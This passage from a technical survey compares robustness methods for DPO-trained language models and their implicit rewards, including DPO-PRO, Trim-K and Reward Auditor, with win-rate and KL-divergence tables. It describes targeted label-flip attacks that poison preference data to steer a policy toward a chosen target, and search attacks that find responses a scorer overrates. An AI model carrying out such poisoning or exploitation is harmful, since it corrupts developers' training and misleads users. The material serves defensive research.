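The worst choice moves q by √(ρ·q(1−q)) against the policy's current ranking, stopping at 0 or 1. The resulting loss is exactly the DPO loss plus a penalty equal to the size of this move times the absolute difference between the two implicit rewards. DPO-PRO therefore penalises large reward differences on pairs where the judge is uncertain. With ρ = 0.1, the move is 0.16 at q = 0.5 and 0.09 at q = 0.9.

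DPO-PRO doesn't adjust the recorded preference probability q when it is 0 or 1, so it treats labels recorded as certain exactly as DPO does. Its guarantee also doesn't cover most confident errors. For example, if the true probability is 0.1 and the recorded one is 0.9, covering the error requires a ρ of about 7, but the largest value in the experiments was 0.3.

The table gives win rates on UltraFeedback for a small language model, Phi-3-mini, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

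| Method | No added noise | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO did worse than both competing methods on clean data and at 30% noise, and better only at 60%. At 60% noise, the recorded preferences favor the wrong response on average, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

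DPO-PRO did better in its intended use, writing reward functions to decide which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a limited supply of phone calls. Measured by human-designed reward functions, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.3 scored 5,797 without added noise, compared with 5,465 for DPO. Adding 30% noise raised the scores to 5,905 and 5,707. The researchers suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that extra noise reduced overfitting. The balance formula above is consistent with this, since some disagreement in the labels makes DPO's target gap finite.

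### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Random noise is a poor model of an attacker who plans which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) try to limit the damage without guessing which labels are wrong. They study log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The direction d is then the difference between the two responses' features, so it stays fixed during training. A developer can therefore calculate the most that flipping any pair could change the gradient, β·‖d‖, before training starts, and the result is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the pair.

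Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the largest possible impact from a dataset of N. Let δ be the largest impact among the remaining pairs. For any attack with at most K flips, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

(error from discarding clean information) + K·δ/(N − K)

If training stays in a bounded region where the loss has some minimum curvature μ, the parameters end up no further from the clean ones than this bound divided by μ, however long training lasts. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K pairs. It can also be very loose, because μ may be tiny. Penalizing distance from the reference model's parameters increases the curvature but also changes the solution on clean data.

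Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 preference pairs from a dataset of Reddit answers in three ways: choosing pairs at random, choosing those with the largest impact, and using an attack that steers the policy towards a chosen target. The table gives the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy over lists of 100 candidate responses, where lower is better.

| Method | No attack | Random | Largest impact | Steered to a target |
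|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Label flips chosen by an attacker to reach a target moved DPO seven times as far as the same number of random flips. The method most robust to random flips, rDPO, was the least robust to the targeted attack, and Dr. DPO did almost as badly. Both results fit the A–C example.

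Trim-K works very well when the pairs it removes are exactly the ones the attacker flipped. Under the steered attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, so about a quarter of the remaining labels were wrong, and it did worse than plain DPO. Adding the penalty fixed this, but most of the improvement came from the penalty rather than the trimming. In a smaller experiment on the same data with only 5% of labels flipped, the penalised methods ended up twice as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO.

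These policies consist of 384 weights on top of a frozen text encoder. A small nonlinear policy gave similar results. Under the steered attack, its divergence was 0.213 for DPO and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. In a full language model, d changes during training, so the impacts calculated at the start can become outdated and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Failures that need no corruption

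Most of the scores in that table measure stability, which a method can achieve by learning little. A policy that stayed identical to the reference model would have the same score in every column. WDPO had the lowest divergence in the comparison under the steered attack, 0.103, but its divergence was already 0.096 with no attack.

The clean DPO policy scores zero because it is the baseline, so its score doesn't measure its quality. Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards ranked almost every paraphrase wrongly after training on correct labels, and many of Rafailov and colleagues' policies got worse within one epoch without any added corruption. Someone can also search for overrated responses after training without access to the data.

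Defending against flipped preference labels could worsen another failure, in which DPO erodes a model's refusals. Razin and colleagues prevented this erosion by keeping only the pairs with the most dissimilar responses. Trim-K removes the pairs whose responses have the most different features. The two methods measure similarity differently, but a developer who trimmed a refusal dataset to guard against attackers might well discard the pairs that keep the model refusing.

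## Whether reward-model robustness scores carry over to directly aligned policies

Researchers designed most robustness scores for explicit reward models, which are used to train other models or to select their answers. Testers can also compute almost all of these scores for a directly aligned policy if they have its reference model, but it is much harder to determine whether the scores predict how the policy behaves.

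A flaw in an explicit reward model can cause a flaw in any policy later trained against it. An implicit reward is produced by the same training run as the policy, and its errors stop changing the policy when that run ends.

### One ranking, many policies

In the limiting case where the gap in implicit reward between any two responses always equals the gap in true reward, the policy is the best possible one under the same KL penalty. A ranking test checks much less than this, because it covers only the responses in its pairs and records which response scored higher but not by how much.

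The size of the gaps matters a great deal. Sharpening a policy by a factor λ changes its implicit reward to

λ·r̂(x,y) + a term that depends only on the prompt

This leaves the order of every pair unchanged for any positive λ, so all the sharpened versions of a policy have the same ranking accuracy on every benchmark. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the implicit reward ranks one of the three pairs correctly at both λ = 1 and λ = 6, but the average mark falls from 0.84 to 0.17.

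The quality of the reference model also matters, but the implicit reward does not measure it. A policy identical to its reference model gives every response an implicit reward of zero, so it ties on every pair and scores 50%, however good or bad its responses are.

These examples prove that ranking accuracy doesn't determine quality. The two could still be correlated among the policies developers actually train, which tend to have similar starting points and training methods.

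### Accuracy and win rate during training

Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible correlation of this kind among summarisation policies of the same size. Training loss was no more informative, although in pre-training and instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed DICE), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, did find a relationship between accuracy and win rate, but it reversed during training. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data for one epoch, and GPT-4 judged 500 of its responses at successive checkpoints. While the model's weights stayed close to their starting values, accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, accuracy kept rising but win rate fell.

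Their measure of accuracy leaves out the reference model. It counts a pair as correct if π(y_w|x) is at least π(y_l|x), and they consider this more relevant in practice because people sample from the policy, not from a ratio of two models. The two measures can differ widely. Let u be the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, and let c be log[π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)], which is positive when the reference model finds the rejected response more likely. Then

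log[ π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ] = u/β − c

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly when u is above zero, but the policy's own probabilities do so only when u exceeds β·c. Suppose c is 20, which can happen just because the chosen response is 20 tokens longer. With β = 0.1, the threshold is u = 2, where the DPO loss on the pair has already fallen from 0.69 at u = 0 to 0.13. When u is between 0 and 2, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability.

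Policies trained with DPO seem to misrank preference pairs often. By the time validation loss was lowest in a five-epoch run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The released models Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B each ranked 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly, whereas an exact solution of the DPO objective would typically get about 99%. Length explains part of the shortfall, since dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the figures to 54% and 53%. Both models are usable chat assistants, so low ranking accuracy is poor evidence of a bad policy.

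The experiment is still relevant to the implicit reward because the DPO loss, which depends only on gaps in implicit reward, was still falling on held-out pairs when the win rate began to drop. So the implicit reward was improving by the standard used to train it while the policy's writing got worse.

Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gap too much damages writing abilities the model acquired in pre-training. They also trained nine variants of the model, multiplying the reference model's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when this factor was larger.

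The reversal may explain why Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship. Suppose five checkpoints have accuracies of 55%, 58%, 61%, 64% and 67%, and win rates of 40%, 48%, 52%, 48% and 40%. The correlation is 0.98 over the first three checkpoints, −0.98 over the last three, and zero over all five. Their comparison included policies from both sides of the peak, so it could have missed a relationship that rises and then falls.

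Even if accuracy is informative early in training, a developer would have to know when it stops being informative. The reversal in the Pythia run comes from one model on one dataset, so it gives no general rule. Finding the turning point for a new model requires measuring the win rate, which accuracy was supposed to predict.

### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

Razin and colleagues tested whether an implicit reward has to come from a policy that can write good answers. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is very hard in general.

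Each prompt described a network that contained at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed such a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that didn't. The researchers trained an explicit and an implicit scorer on these pairs, both from Pythia-1B, and repeated the experiment three times.

Both scorers ranked every training pair correctly. On new pairs, the implicit reward averaged 99.3% accuracy and the explicit one 98.0%. The policy that supplied the implicit reward nevertheless wrote no correct cycles, even on the training networks, where a correct answer had been the chosen response.

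The proof that this is possible constructs a policy from any reference model by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the ranking accuracy is 100%. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β).

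With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy produces one about once in 45 million, even though its implicit reward always ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict behaviour from accuracy. But it shows a lack of ability rather than damage from preference training, since a small language model probably couldn't solve the problem to begin with. Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment is more worrying because DPO training made their model worse at solving problems. In ordinary conversation, writing a decent answer is probably not much harder than recognising one, so the gap between accuracy and behaviour may be smaller there.

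### Predicting how another policy will turn out

The best evidence that a robustness score can predict a policy's performance comes from *Reward Auditor*. It selected ten reward models from its audit, five that had lost little confidence when the text changed and five that had lost a lot. It then used PPO to train two policies against each reward model, all starting from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One policy trained normally, while the other trained on prompts with disturbances such as typing errors and received instructions to write in altered styles. A language model then compared the two policies' answers on content alone.

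The more vulnerable the reward model had been in the audit, the worse the disturbed policy did against its normally trained counterpart (rank correlation −0.881). A simpler predictor, the change in each reward model's ranking accuracy when the text changes, had a correlation of only −0.261 with the outcome, which is not statistically significant for ten models. Lost confidence therefore seems to reflect something that ranking accuracy does not.

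The figure of −0.881 probably overstates how well the audit would predict results for a typical group of reward models, because the researchers picked models from the two ends of the scale. If every low-risk model did better than every high-risk one, but the audit predicted nothing about the order within each group of five, the rank correlation would still average −0.76. Choosing the ten models to differ in lost confidence also favours lost confidence over accuracy as a predictor.

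The outcome is also narrow because it compares each policy only with its own counterpart. A reward model that produced two equally bad policies would therefore look perfectly robust.

The study offers little evidence about direct alignment. The whole audit included only two DPO-trained models, so at least eight of the ten were not trained with DPO. Any DPO-trained model among them would still have served as a fixed scorer for a different policy. Direct alignment on a fixed dataset uses no scorer to rate new responses during training, so the disturbed half of the experiment has no exact counterpart. The closest equivalent would be to disturb the preference pairs, train again with DPO, and test whether an audit of the original policy predicted the damage.

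Lin and colleagues' trial of repeated training comes closer because one of its scorers was an implicit reward. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, starting both from an instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then ran two more rounds of DPO on responses to a different set of prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

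| Labeller | Starting model | After ordinary DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Two rounds with explicit labels improved on ordinary DPO by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for implicit labels. This fits the explicit reward's better ranking accuracy on unfamiliar data. But this is a single comparison on one small model with no margin of error, and implicit labels gave much larger gains in the DICE experiments after they were corrected for length.

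In both studies, the scorer shapes a policy other than the one it came from, so it makes sense that a better scorer would produce a better policy. Neither study tests whether a DPO policy with a more robust implicit reward itself writes better answers. In the Gemma trial, the policy that supplied the implicit reward had a win rate of 10.09%, and that figure would have been the same regardless of how well its reward labelled the later pairs.

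Scores don't always carry over even when the reward model is explicit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also cite RewardBench 2 results in which high scores could fail to carry over if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

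Lamparth and colleagues offer a general explanation for such failures by studying what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers. The outcome depends on whether the policy's true quality improves and whether another bias changes as a side effect.

| Effect on true quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful fix | Contaminated success |
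| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Developers usually check a fix on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of prompts and responses such as a benchmark. The paper's first theorem states that no score based only on such a collection can reliably tell these four outcomes apart. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference model. The original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and every measured feature have the same distribution across the collection in all four cases, so any score based on the collection is also the same, even one that uses the true quality of every response. Yet the best policy for the corrected reward leads to a different outcome in each case.

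An invented example shows how this can happen. A prompt has three possible responses: a long, padded one that deserves a mark of 0.5, a short, correct one that deserves 1, and a short, confident but wrong one that deserves 0. The original reward gives them 3, 2 and 1, which overrates the padded response. The fix takes 1.5 points off that response, so the rewards become 1.5, 2 and 1. The original reward ranks two of the three pairs correctly and the fixed reward ranks all three correctly, so the fixed reward would get a perfect score on a ranking benchmark.

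Suppose two reference models both write the padded response half the time. Model A writes the correct response the other half of the time. Model B writes the wrong response 49% of the time and the correct one 1% of the time. With β = 1, the best policies before and after the fix are as follows.

| | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and padded | 73% | 38% | 88% | 61% |
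| Short and correct | 27% | 62% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Short, confident and wrong | 0% | 0% | 12% | 37% |
| Average mark | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The fix works as intended with model A, but with model B, most of the probability taken from the padded response goes to the confident wrong one, and the average mark falls.

The theorem also matters for direct alignment, and Lamparth and colleagues extend their framework to DPO. If A and B in the example are the reference models for two DPO policies whose implicit rewards have the same gaps as the rewards above, those policies are exactly the ones in the table. Two DPO policies can therefore have identical implicit rewards on a benchmark, up to a constant for each prompt, and still behave completely differently.

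A tester of a DPO policy has the advantage of knowing the reference model's probabilities, which are needed to compute the implicit reward. In this example, those probabilities make the danger obvious. They help much less with real responses, because a benchmark contains only a few responses to each prompt and the policy could word a bad answer in many other ways.

The theorem proves only that an audit score cannot be right for every possible reference model. Audit scores could still be right most of the time in practice.

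The second theorem gives a sufficient test for identifying which of the four outcomes has occurred. In addition to using the audit data, the tester samples from the best policy for the original reward and the best policy for the corrected one. They measure the average true quality of each policy's responses and the average level of every bias on a list. The changes in these averages identify the outcome. The proof is short because these changes define the outcomes.

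The assumptions are more demanding. Both policies must be exact optima for their rewards under the KL penalty, and the relevant averages must exist. No bias on the list may be exactly determined by the others, and the features must meet a further technical condition. The tester must also know the true quality of responses and which features are irrelevant to it.

A directly aligned policy meets the optimality assumption automatically, so the tester can sample from it without extra reinforcement learning. True quality is much harder to determine, since a gold judge only approximates it. A bias that isn't on the list can also grow unnoticed, and averages can hide rare but serious failures.

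### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues also produced bias substitution in real training. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhang and colleagues had fooled with gibberish. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The table shows averages over four runs at each setting.

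| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty must have caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage.

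The researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to overconfidence, since a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident text. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out the right fact.

They found a related problem when they tested a published method for removing length bias from five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But the correlation within each prompt matters more, because a policy's responses to the same prompt compete with each other. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all tended to give shorter responses higher scores afterwards, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one.

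The work above involves explicit reward models, but developers also try to remove biases from directly aligned policies. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes, including some for DPO. With five of them, including a method by Park and colleagues for controlling length in DPO, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, the papers reported that the policy improved but didn't adequately check for other biases. For the remaining thirteen, the papers didn't measure the policy's quality.

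### What each score is good for

The table summarises the main scores. For a directly aligned policy, "its own behaviour" means the quality of what that policy writes.

| Score | Can testers compute it for a directly aligned policy? | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Yes, with the right reference model | Probably how well the implicit reward labels data for other policies, but not its own behaviour | Lin and colleagues support its use for labelling. Rafailov and colleagues found no link to win rate within a model size, and Chen and colleagues found one that reversed |
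| Perturbation tests | Yes, but effect sizes depend on β | For explicit rewards, how much a policy suffers when its training is disturbed. For its own behaviour, unknown | *Reward Auditor*, with ten reward models and PPO |
| Search attacks | Yes, but an unrestricted search would almost always succeed | How another policy could exploit the scorer. It reveals the policy's own behaviour only if the policy is likely to write the responses found | Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training, which used only explicit rewards |
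| Time to degradation | Yes, with a gold judge | Its own behaviour under more training of the same kind | Rafailov and colleagues' quality curves, though the peak depends on β, the loss and the judge |

Time to degradation is the only one of these scores that measures the policy's own writing directly, which is why it takes the most compute. Ranking accuracy takes the least compute and has the most evidence against it.

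### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would compute robustness scores for many directly aligned policies and check whether the scores correlate with bad behavior. Researchers could train about 85 DPO policies from one reference model and one preference dataset, varying the random seed, β and the share of reversed labels. With that many, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With ten, as in the PPO study, they could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.78. Checkpoints from the same run wouldn't count as separate policies, because they aren't independent.

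Before reading any outputs, the researchers would measure how accurately each implicit reward ranks ordinary and reworded pairs, how much its confidence drops when the text changes, and how well it withstands a search through plausible responses. People would then judge each policy's answers to ordinary and difficult prompts and count the plainly bad ones. With 2,500 comparisons for each policy, the win rate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The analysis should compare policies at similar KL divergences from the reference policy, since both accuracy and quality change as that divergence grows.

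The researchers would also freeze each implicit reward and train a new policy against it. They would use a weaker KL penalty, so that the best policy is no longer the one that supplied the reward. If a robustness score predicts the quality of the new policies but not of the original ones, it is useful for choosing a labeller but not for judging a DPO policy. If it predicts both equally well, scores built for explicit reward models carry over to directly aligned policies.

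Even if the robustness score correlates with answer quality, cleaner labels might have improved both. To check this, researchers could add reworded pairs to the training data of half the policies and the same number of ordinary new pairs to the other half. If the reworded pairs improved the score but not the answers, raising the score would not be worth the effort. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with a reference model from another family, because the result could depend on which one they used.
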